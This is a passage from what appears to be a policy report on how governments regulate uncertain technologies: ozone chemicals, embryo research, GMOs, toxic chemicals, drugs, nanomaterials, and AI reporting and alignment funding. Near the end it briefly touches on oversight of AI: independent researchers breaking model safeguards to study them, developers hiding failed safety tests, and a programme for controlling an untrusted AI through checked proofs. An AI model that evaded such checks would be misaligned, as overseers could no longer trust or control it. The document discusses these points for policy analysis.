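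The treaty also made stricter rules the default. The 50 per cent cut would apply unless two-thirds of the voting countries, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a country that wanted more time could not get it by blocking a decision. Companies could not easily escape the rules by moving to countries outside the treaty, because members had to ban imports of CFCs from those countries. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years.

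The first panels covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined their findings into options for changing the treaty. The scientists had found that winter ozone over the northern hemisphere fell by 3 to 5 per cent between 1969 and 1986, more than known natural processes could explain. The treaty's members agreed in June 1990 to end production of the listed CFCs by 2000, less than three years after agreeing to a 50 per cent cut. The next assessment found losses in spring and summer as well, and in November 1992 the members brought the deadline forward to 1 January 1996.

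The panels reported reassuring findings too. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), to which 304 scientists contributed, lowered the estimate of the damage done by methyl bromide, a fumigant. It also found that ozone losses outside the polar regions had been smaller than the previous assessment projected. Experts who report such results are more credible when they ask for tighter limits.

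Substitutes made the quick revisions affordable. DuPont had identified several by 1980, but it said in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to develop them, and that with the right incentives it could supply them in volume in about five years. Governments that waited for substitutes before legislating might therefore have waited a long time. Some of the first replacements also damaged ozone, though much less, and the members later used the treaty to phase those out. In 2016 they extended the treaty to cover another group of replacements, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate.

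Chlorine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather made the 2026 hole worse, but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, considers the long-term recovery on track. The treaty still does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions of these chemicals, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

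### Embryo research under licence in Britain

The uncertainty over human embryos was partly moral. In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a technique that also let scientists study embryos outside the womb. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the law. Biologists could explain how an embryo develops, but no experiment could show when it deserves protection, so the committee had little to gain from waiting for more research.

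The Warnock committee's 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days. At about that point a structure called the primitive streak appears and the embryo begins to form the layers of cells that later become organs, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*. The embryo can also no longer split into twins. Warnock admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

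Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill that would have stopped embryo research won a large majority in its first main vote in the House of Commons, but failed only because opponents used up the time for debate. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which gave Parliament a working example when it passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

The Act made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, whoever paid for the work. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants the licences and inspects laboratories. Applicants must show that the project serves a purpose listed in law and cannot be done without human embryos. No licence can permit anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

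Parliament made some of these rules easier to change than others. Ministers can add research purposes through regulations, which need Parliament's approval but not a new act. The first list focused on infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. In 2001 ministers added serious disease in general, which allowed research on embryonic stem cells. The HFEA can also license new methods under the existing rules, as it did in 2016 when it allowed a London laboratory to edit the genes of embryos.

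The definition of an embryo caused more trouble. The drafters had assumed that every embryo came from fertilisation, but in 1996 scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without it. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament had to pass an emergency law against cloning babies. Higher courts later interpreted the Act more broadly. Biologists have since learned to grow structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos, which again raises the question of what the law covers.

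For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* describes the limit as largely theoretical when Parliament adopted it. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The HFEA has since recommended extending it to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* says this could help researchers understand miscarriage and genetic conditions. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the change, argues that the present limit discourages even projects that would come close to 14 days.

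Parliament had not changed the limit when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics prepared a briefing on it in June 2026. The council was due to publish a longer report that autumn, according to HFEA (2026). The regulator, HFEA, has publicly proposed wider reforms since 2020, and its *Modernising fertility law* notes that successive ministers have accepted the need for change.

This delay is a disadvantage, but the limit may have been valuable partly because it was hard to change. People who were uneasy about embryo research could accept it because the law would stop scientists at a fixed point. If Parliament had moved that point as soon as scientists reached it, the promise would have meant little. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson accepts that scientific possibility alone does not justify a new law, though he wants a more flexible one. A review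 date in the 1990 Act would have made Parliament reconsider the limit without giving scientists the power to move it.

### The American bar on federal funds

The United States has no equivalent of the 1990 Act. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any federally funded research on IVF. The board lapsed in 1980 and the government did not replace it, so agencies could not fund this research. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. In 1996 it added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the budget of NIH's parent department, prohibiting the department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has kept renewing the amendment.

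The amendment does not apply to private money. Some states restrict embryo research, but elsewhere a company or clinic can carry it out without a national licence. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells with funds from Geron, a biotechnology company. He worked in a separate laboratory to avoid using federally funded equipment.

Banning funding for research is worse for oversight than attaching conditions to it. NIH could make universities set up biosafety committees because it was paying for recombinant DNA research. It had no such influence over embryo research that it was forbidden to fund. Scientists relied on professional guidelines instead, and in 2016 the New York team stopped its experiment before day 14 although no federal law required it to.

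The bar spared taxpayers who regard embryo research as killing from having to pay for it, an important aim for its supporters. But it let private laboratories continue to destroy embryos, and it left the country without a national authority that kept track of their work. The effect on science is harder to judge. Researchers with federal grants had to keep their embryo work separate, while companies and some states provided their own money. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. British scientists accepted much tighter control in return for clear legal permission and access to public funds.

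### Modified organisms in Europe

In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), before European farmers grew any modified crops commercially. One covered modified microbes in laboratories and factories. The other required a risk assessment and then official consent before anyone could release GMOs into the environment or sell them.

The law defined a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The directive on release exempted plants that breeders had produced by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, although this causes random mutations throughout the plant's DNA. Breeders had used the method for decades without apparent harm. In 1990 a definition based on method was a reasonable way to find the unfamiliar cases, because nobody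 had enough experience to say which modified plants might be dangerous.

Public trust then collapsed, mostly for reasons unrelated to modified plants. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. Shipments of modified American soya reached Europe later that year. From 1998 to 2004 European governments approved no new modified crops. In 2001 they replaced the directive on release with a stricter one that limited each consent to ten years, and in 2003 they added rules on labelling and tracing.

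Critics argue that the law then became locked in. By 2010 the European Union had funded more than 130 projects on the safety of GMOs, and the European Commission concluded from them that the technology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than others, although they reported serious problems with weeds that had become resistant to herbicides. These findings could not exempt a safe type of plant from the procedure, because the law applied to the method. European farmers have grown almost no modified crop except an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998.

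The definition produced its oddest result when applied to gene editing, which lets breeders make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's DNA. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants were GMOs and that the exemption for mutations covered only older methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed a full risk assessment, even if an identical plant could have arisen by chance, while a plant with many random changes from radiation needed none.

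Defenders of the law reply that hazard was never the only issue. Some people object to patents on seeds or to the power of a few large companies. Others want to support organic farming or to know how their food was made. Evidence that a crop is safe to eat does not answer these objections, and a rule based on the method used to produce the crop gives people the information they want. The EU partly accepted this argument in 2015, when it let member states ban growing approved GMOs for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy. More than half of the states did so in all or part of their territory.

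The reply justifies labels better than it justifies the approval procedure. Before 2015, a government that opposed modified crops for social or economic reasons generally had to present its objection as a doubt about safety. It could then ask for more studies, but no result would have satisfied it. Risk assessments became a substitute for a debate about values, and applicants, scientists and the public all had reason to be frustrated.

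### The reform of 2026

In 2023, the European Commission proposed new rules for plants that breeders produce through targeted mutations or by adding genes from plants that could naturally cross with them. The European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories. The first is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law treats these like conventional plants once officials have verified that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes fall into the second category and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

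The reform moves the law towards judging a plant by its characteristics, but some of its compromises still depend on how breeders made the plant. At Parliament's request, the first category excludes edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, although breeders can develop herbicide-tolerant plants by older methods without GMO authorisation. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category, and member states can still ban growing those in the second, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, regret that edited farm animals and microbes remain under the old law.

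EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) includes a complaint that the reform abolishes minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records that the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary objected because they thought the decision belonged to member states rather than the EU. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. The law will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

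### What makes an early law easy or hard to correct

| Rule | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal limits on listed chemicals (1987) | Member countries, by a weighted vote that binds all of them | A 50 per cent cut became a phase-out in under three years |
| British list of research purposes (1990) | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Ministers extended it in 2001 |
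| British 14-day limit (1990) | Parliament, by a new act | No change by June 2026 |
| European definition of a GMO (1990) | EU institutions, by new legislation | A partial exemption for edited plants will apply from 2028 |

The easiest rules to correct were numbers and lists that could be changed without reopening the whole law. Parliament and the treaty's negotiators put their basic commitments in the main text and left details, such as research purposes or the size of a cut, to a faster procedure. The European definition determined which plants needed authorisation, so changing it meant reopening the entire political argument.

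A law also works better when it uses a measure close to the harm. The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so members can compare an old CFC with a new substitute on the same scale. The European law instead relied on how a plant was produced, which became a worse guide to its risk as methods improved. The computing-power thresholds in some AI rules also become a worse guide to risk as methods improve.

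Regular reviews are useful but not enough. The European Commission had to report on experience with the 2001 directive every three years, but governments did not have to decide anything as a result. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not have to act on their panels' findings either, but the 50 per cent cut would take effect even if they did nothing. In Europe, a deadlocked vote left a company waiting for an answer. Whoever benefits from the default, meaning what happens when no decision is made, has little reason to compromise, so legislators should choose it as carefully as the rule itself.

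Commercial interests also differed between the two cases. Once limits on CFCs were coming, the large producers could profit from selling substitutes, and a faster phase-out would bring them customers sooner. In Europe, organic farmers and shops had built businesses on food without GMOs, and most consumers saw no benefit from modified crops, so they had little reason to ask for looser rules. The same procedures might not have worked as well for ozone if the producers had had no substitutes to sell.

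The ozone treaty is also a better example of how to tighten a rule than of how to loosen one. Its members have relaxed it mainly through narrow exemptions, such as one for asthma inhalers that still needed CFCs, and have never had to admit that a listed chemical was harmless. By contrast, NIH's main revisions to its recombinant DNA rules all loosened them. A legislature that does not know whether a risk is large or small needs a procedure for both tightening and loosening its rules, and it should say in advance what evidence would justify each.

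## Requiring developers to produce the evidence: chemicals, drugs and nanomaterials

The American ban on CFC spray cans and the British embryo act limited what people could do. A government that does not yet know where to set a limit can make developers test their products or report what they already know about them. A grant can pay for the same experiment, but the scientist who receives it has no right to see a company's records. In 1830, steamboat owners could turn away investigators the Treasury sent to ask about explosions. A rule requiring evidence would have made the owners answer and pay for any tests.

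It is reasonable to make the company pay for the evidence, because it expects to profit from the product and usually knows the most about it. But the company also has the most to lose from a bad result, so the state has to check its work.

### What the law has to settle

Legislators have to decide which companies must report and when they must do it. If every company must report, small firms may spend more on paperwork than their products are worth, but a narrower rule can leave out the product that turns out to be dangerous. A slow regulator delays products if companies must report before selling, but lets untested products go on sale if companies only have to report when asked.

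Someone then has to verify the report by repeating the calculations, inspecting the laboratory or sending in an independent auditor. Finally, the law should specify the consequence of a bad result, which may be a ban, a warning label or no action.

Making companies pay for tests also affects which products reach the market. Suppose a new solvent would earn its maker $200,000 and the required test costs $300,000. The maker will drop the solvent whether or not it is harmful, and nobody will learn if it was. A publicly funded test would not have this effect.

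### Chemicals: showing risk before asking for data

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA make companies test a chemical only if EPA first found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it. EPA also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more.

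EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a single testing rule could take two to ten years (*Chemical Regulation*, 2005). By 2005, EPA had issued such rules for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory. About 62,000 of the chemicals on the inventory were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979.

A company had to notify EPA 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run any tests. Only about 15 per cent of these notices contained health or safety data. When data were missing, EPA compared the new chemical with similar ones that had already been tested. A 2001 industry study of one class of chemicals found that EPA's models predicted harm to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter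 of cases.

The Act also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because a company that learned of a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately. Companies generally did not have to submit results showing that an existing chemical was harmless, although EPA wanted such results to improve its models.

EPA's reviews of new chemicals still had some effect. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted, sometimes after EPA said it planned to require tests or other controls. An EPA official thought some companies doubted they would earn back the cost of testing. As with the imaginary solvent, some of those chemicals may have been dangerous and others harmless.

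Outsiders could do little to check the results. About 95 per cent of the notices included information that the company claimed was confidential, and EPA generally could not share it with state officials or foreign governments. EPA challenged about 14 of these claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. This suggests that more staff would have made more data public, although it does not show that most claims were unjustified, because EPA had picked ones that looked that way.

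Even when tests showed a danger, EPA did not always act. The 1991 GAO report *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* describes three chemicals that EPA acknowledged were dangerous. One, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers. EPA took no action on any of the three because it judged that they posed no significant or unreasonable risk, though its managers had no criteria for making that judgement.

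EPA reviewed more than 100 studies of asbestos, concluded that it could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 banned it in almost all products. Two years later a federal appeals court sent parts of the ban back to the agency. The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court found that EPA had not properly compared the ban with milder rules. EPA had plenty of evidence about asbestos, but the Act's standard of proof limited how far the agency could act on it.

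One voluntary programme did better than the testing rules. In 1998 EPA found that only 7 per cent of the 2,863 chemicals that companies produced or imported in the largest amounts had public data on all six basic measures of toxicity and behaviour in the environment, while 43 per cent had none. It asked companies for the missing data, and they agreed to supply it for most of these chemicals. But in 2006 GAO found that the industry had not agreed to provide data on more than 200 of them. Voluntary programmes can supply a great deal of routine information, but they may miss the products that matter most to a regulator.

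### The reform of 2016

GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2009) recommended giving EPA stronger powers to obtain safety data from industry. Congress did so in June 2016, when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. If EPA needs information for a review, it can now require a company to test a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It can do so by order, which is much quicker than making a rule.

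EPA must now reach a decision about a new chemical's risk before a company can start making it. Previously, the company could start if 90 days passed without an objection. EPA must also work through the chemicals already on the market, normally completing each full evaluation within three years, and must limit any unreasonable risk it finds. Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. Most confidentiality claims now expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

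Even with its new powers, EPA has been slow and has missed many of its deadlines. But in March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, it banned chrysotile, the only form that American companies still imported.

### Drugs: proof before sale

American law required drug makers to produce safety evidence much earlier. From 1938 a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within a set period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data and had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The company had meanwhile supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called trials.

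In October 1962, Congress amended the law to require drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval. Makers also had to report harmful effects discovered after the drug went on sale. The requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

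The FDA applied this demand to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise expert panels to review them. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades without finding out that they didn't work. In Gans's model, people learn about a technology by using it, but these doctors had no untreated patients for comparison and could easily mistake a natural recovery for a cure.

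The drawbacks are harder to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Part of the decline probably had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof of effectiveness. They found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain.

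Testing costs particularly discouraged companies from developing drugs for rare diseases, which have few buyers. In 1983 Congress responded with tax credits, research grants and seven years of protection from competition for such drugs. Companies still had to test the drugs, but public money paid part of the cost. This combination is sensible when a product is worth more to society than to the company that makes it.

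The 1962 amendments could require proof because researchers already had an accepted way of providing it. They had used randomised trials since the 1940s, and could usually agree on what counted as a recovery or a death. AI alignment has no accepted test, but a legislature could still require developers to disclose the tests they run and the results.

### Nanomaterials: what volunteers reported

Nanomaterials contain structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, or 100 billionths of a metre. At that size a familiar substance can gain useful new properties, some of which may also make it harmful. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The Act supported research across many federal agencies, including work on health and environmental effects, but placed no duty on the companies making the materials.

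EPA could not easily use its chemical law to fill the gap. The agency treated a nanoscale form of a listed chemical as the same substance if the molecules were the same, even though its size made it unfamiliar. The maker therefore did not have to notify EPA of a new chemical.

The British government first tried a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials. Defra (2009), the environment department, explained that there was very little evidence about the risks and that it wanted to understand them better before debating what controls were appropriate. The scheme opened in September 2006. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, and *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson 2008) noted that none had arrived in the latest quarter. It closed that September with 11, according to *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (CSEP Library 2009). Nine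 came from industry and two from academia. Defra had received 37 replies to its consultation on whether to set up the scheme.

EPA opened its own voluntary programme in January 2008, after approaching more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) counts 29 companies and associations that had submitted information on 123 materials by 8 December 2008, about a year before the programme was due to end. EPA estimated that participants had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough because EPA took its list of materials from two databases that relied on manufacturers' unchecked descriptions of their products.

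Most participants described their materials and safety practices, but very few provided toxicity studies. EPA also invited companies to develop new test data, but only four agreed, and it concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". EPA still called the programme a success, with some reason, because it had identified several companies that should already have notified the agency about carbon nanotubes and similar materials. But EPA received little of the information it most needed to judge the risks.

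A company that publishes worrying results about its own product may lose customers to a rival that has published nothing. A compulsory rule removes much of this disadvantage because the rival must report too. The United States took eight more years to adopt one. EPA proposed the rule in April 2015, published the final version on 12 January 2017, and later moved the starting date to 14 August 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) calls it the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials.

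The rule requires companies to report what a material is, how they make it and in what quantity, who or what may come into contact with it, and any existing information about its effects (EPA, 2017). They must report once for each form already in production, and before they start making each new form. They do not have to run any tests. EPA therefore learns what is on the market, but it will receive no toxicity data on a material if no company has studied its toxicity.

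| | Chemicals under the 1976 Act | Chemicals since 2016 | Drugs since 1962 | Nanomaterials since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide evidence | Companies covered by a testing rule | Companies covered by a rule or order | Anyone who wants to sell a new drug | Companies that make or process certain nanoscale materials |
| What sets off the duty | An EPA finding of possible risk or large exposure | EPA's need for information in a review | The wish to sell | Making or processing the material |
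| Who checks it | EPA | EPA | FDA | EPA |
| What follows a bad result | Limits only if EPA proves unreasonable risk and picks the least burdensome measure | EPA must limit any unreasonable risk | The drug stays off the market | Nothing automatic |

### Proposals for AI

Developers of AI models also hold information that outsiders lack, including internal test results and records of failures. Casper and colleagues argue that the public evidence about AI is skewed as well as incomplete. Researchers can easily catch a model making an openly racist statement, but subtle bias and the effect of millions of conversations on society are harder to measure. Many tests meant to measure harmlessness measure a model's general ability instead. Companies with a stake in regulation also do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers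 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

A government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to deal with harms that are easy to measure and neglect others. The neglected harms may not be large, but the lack of evidence for them is a poor reason to think they are small.

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak science can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those would improve the science.

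They propose fifteen aims. The first is a government institute that studies risks and tests models. Developers would have to:

- register their most advanced models and describe each one's basic features and intended behaviour;
- assess its risks, have an independent party assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them;
- monitor the model after release and report serious incidents;
- document their security, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down.

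The public would see edited versions of these documents, and regulators would see everything. The remaining aims are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare one developer's documents with another's. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen aims and the United Kingdom one.

The power to compare documents would address a problem that also arose with chemicals. Lawyers often advise companies not to write about their products' dangers, because a court may later read what they wrote. An engineer who records a fault can therefore make the company easier to sue. If every developer had to keep such records, the one with the fewest would look worst in court. Lawyers might still teach engineers to record only harmless generalities, so someone with technical knowledge would have to read the records.

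Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors started out more cautious but reached similar proposals. Their 2024 article asked for strong evidence first and set out milestones that Casper and his co-authors called "unworkably vague". By 2025 Bommasani and his colleagues were arguing that policy should produce evidence as well as rely on it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, and track harms afterwards. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because trying to break a model's safeguards to study them may violate the company's terms of service.

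The two groups still differ over who should have to report. Casper and his co-authors defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, at least for process rules, because the worst likely mistake is some unnecessary paperwork for a company. Bommasani and his co-authors are wary of relying on such measures alone. For example, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for one of the best systems available. A threshold set too high does more harm than unnecessary paperwork, because the regulator gets no reports on the models below it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model.

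Winter and Bullock base their wider argument on option value. Nobody knows what the most powerful AI systems will be able to do, and governments have often regulated new technology badly when they tried to predict it. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home recording of music that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But a government that waits until a danger is obvious to start hiring experts and building secure channels for information will be years too late. Winter and Bullock therefore want the government to avoid restrictive rules for now while preparing to make good ones later.

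Winter and Bullock would begin with two kinds of disclosure. Companies would publish what they can without helping competitors, and give more sensitive details to a government office. The Biden administration proposed a federal rule requiring companies to report such details, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent audits would then check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.

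They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. That argument is too generous because it would support almost any project with some chance of helping, so officials can't use it to choose which one to fund. A shortage of qualified people would also limit the work before money did. Reporting duties are cheap enough to justify on ordinary assumptions, without this argument.

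### What companies offer when a regulator asks

American agencies already invite evidence when they publish a proposal for comment. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not statistically significantly more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly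 more than another.

These results count against the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical studies in public comments. Companies can still influence officials through lobbying and the press. Citation counts also don't measure the quality of the sources, and a business could describe its own unpublished results without citing anything. But Tran and her colleagues see a conflict between businesses' calls for evidence-based policy and the thin evidence those businesses supply. An agency that only asks for comments may receive a good summary of published research, mostly from people who do not build the models, but it can't be sure of seeing a developer's internal tests unless the law requires the developer to submit them.

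### Objections to reporting duties

Critics worry that reporting duties will produce paperwork without insight. The EPA received tens of thousands of notices about new chemicals, most without any test data. State laws on frontier AI carry a similar risk. Winter and Bullock observe that these laws essentially require companies to publish documents like those they already published voluntarily. Such a law at least stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice. To learn more, a regulator has to ask questions whose answers could embarrass the company. The FDA expects a company to say before a major trial what result would count as success. AI developers could similarly specify what would count as failure before they run a test.

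A company may also disclose only what suits it. Erick Turner and his colleagues showed in 2008 how this can happen even under a strict law. They compared 74 trials of antidepressants in the FDA's files with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals had published only three as negative and 11 in a way that made the result look favourable, while 22 had not been published. The FDA had seen all the results, but doctors who relied on the journals saw a much more favourable selection.

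By then Congress had required companies to register most drug trials publicly at the start and, in many cases, to post the results. AI developers could likewise register their main safety tests before running them, so that outsiders would notice a missing result. This would work less well for AI, because a clinical trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, while a developer can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. Auditors with access to the company's computers would have a better chance of finding the earlier attempts.

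Companies worry, conversely, that reports will give governments an excuse for heavier regulation. Casper and his co-authors reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. Winter and Bullock consider a related fear, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. To guard against this, they would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also note that a power to collect information is harder to abuse than a power to ban.

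The history of chemical regulation gives more support to the fear that reporting will be the last step instead of the first. For forty years EPA could collect some information about dangerous chemicals but could rarely restrict them, and Congress could point to the 1976 Act as proof that it had dealt with the problem. A legislature that starts with reporting should therefore decide at the same time what the regulator may do about a bad result, and how much proof the regulator will need before acting. Companies may resist this, but they will probably resist more once a report has identified whose product is at fault.

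## What governments now fund and require on AI alignment

As of December 2026, Britain addresses the risk of misaligned AI mostly through research, and the European Union mostly through law. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but two states have passed their own, and in June 2026 federal officials used export controls to make a company withdraw two models. None of these governments makes much use of funding conditions.

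### Public money for alignment research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body, founded in 2023, that tests advanced models and pays for research on them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. Few people worked on alignment, so AISI invited applications from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

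Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies whose products the researchers study, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The history of the tobacco companies' research council is a reason to watch such an arrangement closely. But a public body runs the project, and a finding that a popular method of supervising AI does not work would serve the project's purpose even though it would embarrass the donors.

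Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative science, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to get useful work out of an AI system without needing to trust it. Experts would describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, in a mathematical model and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI would propose a plan along with a proof that the plan avoids those outcomes, and a much simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee holds only as far as the mathematical model is accurate, so the method suits engineering problems better than open-ended conversation.

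The largest recent sum goes to AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October for testing new systems, research and technical standards, so only part of it will pay for work on alignment. Most of the other security spending in the package deals with people who misuse AI, so a large budget for "AI safety" can include little for finding out whether models do what their developers intend. The misuse spending includes £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

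American public funding is more scattered. In 2023, the National Science Foundation, which supports university research, awarded $10.9 million in the first round of a programme on safe machine learning, with help from the private funder Open Philanthropy. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funds work on mathematical guarantees of how AI systems perform.

The nearest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 under another name, and a later secretary could close it. A bill to establish the centre in law would make closing it harder, but its staff would still need separate powers to demand a model or a test result.

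| Money | Amount | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, by February 2026 | £27 million | $36 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | $79 million |
| Extra funding for AISI, October 2026 | £120 million | $161 million |
| Private grant to Resolution, an alignment research group | $160 million | $160 million |
| Shares sold in Anthropic's public offering, November 2026 | $81 billion | $81 billion |

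The dollar figures use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the last figure comes from the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). One private grant nearly matches the extra money for AISI, and the share sale was about 500 times as large as either. The table shows how little a government could influence such a company by offering or withholding a grant. It doesn't compare public and private spending on alignment, because developers spend most of their capital on computers and staff.

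Small grants can still buy important results, as Bache's boiler experiments showed. A mathematician working on alignment may need little more than a salary. But researchers who want to study the most advanced models also need the developers' permission, which public money does not guarantee.

### Why grant terms miss frontier developers

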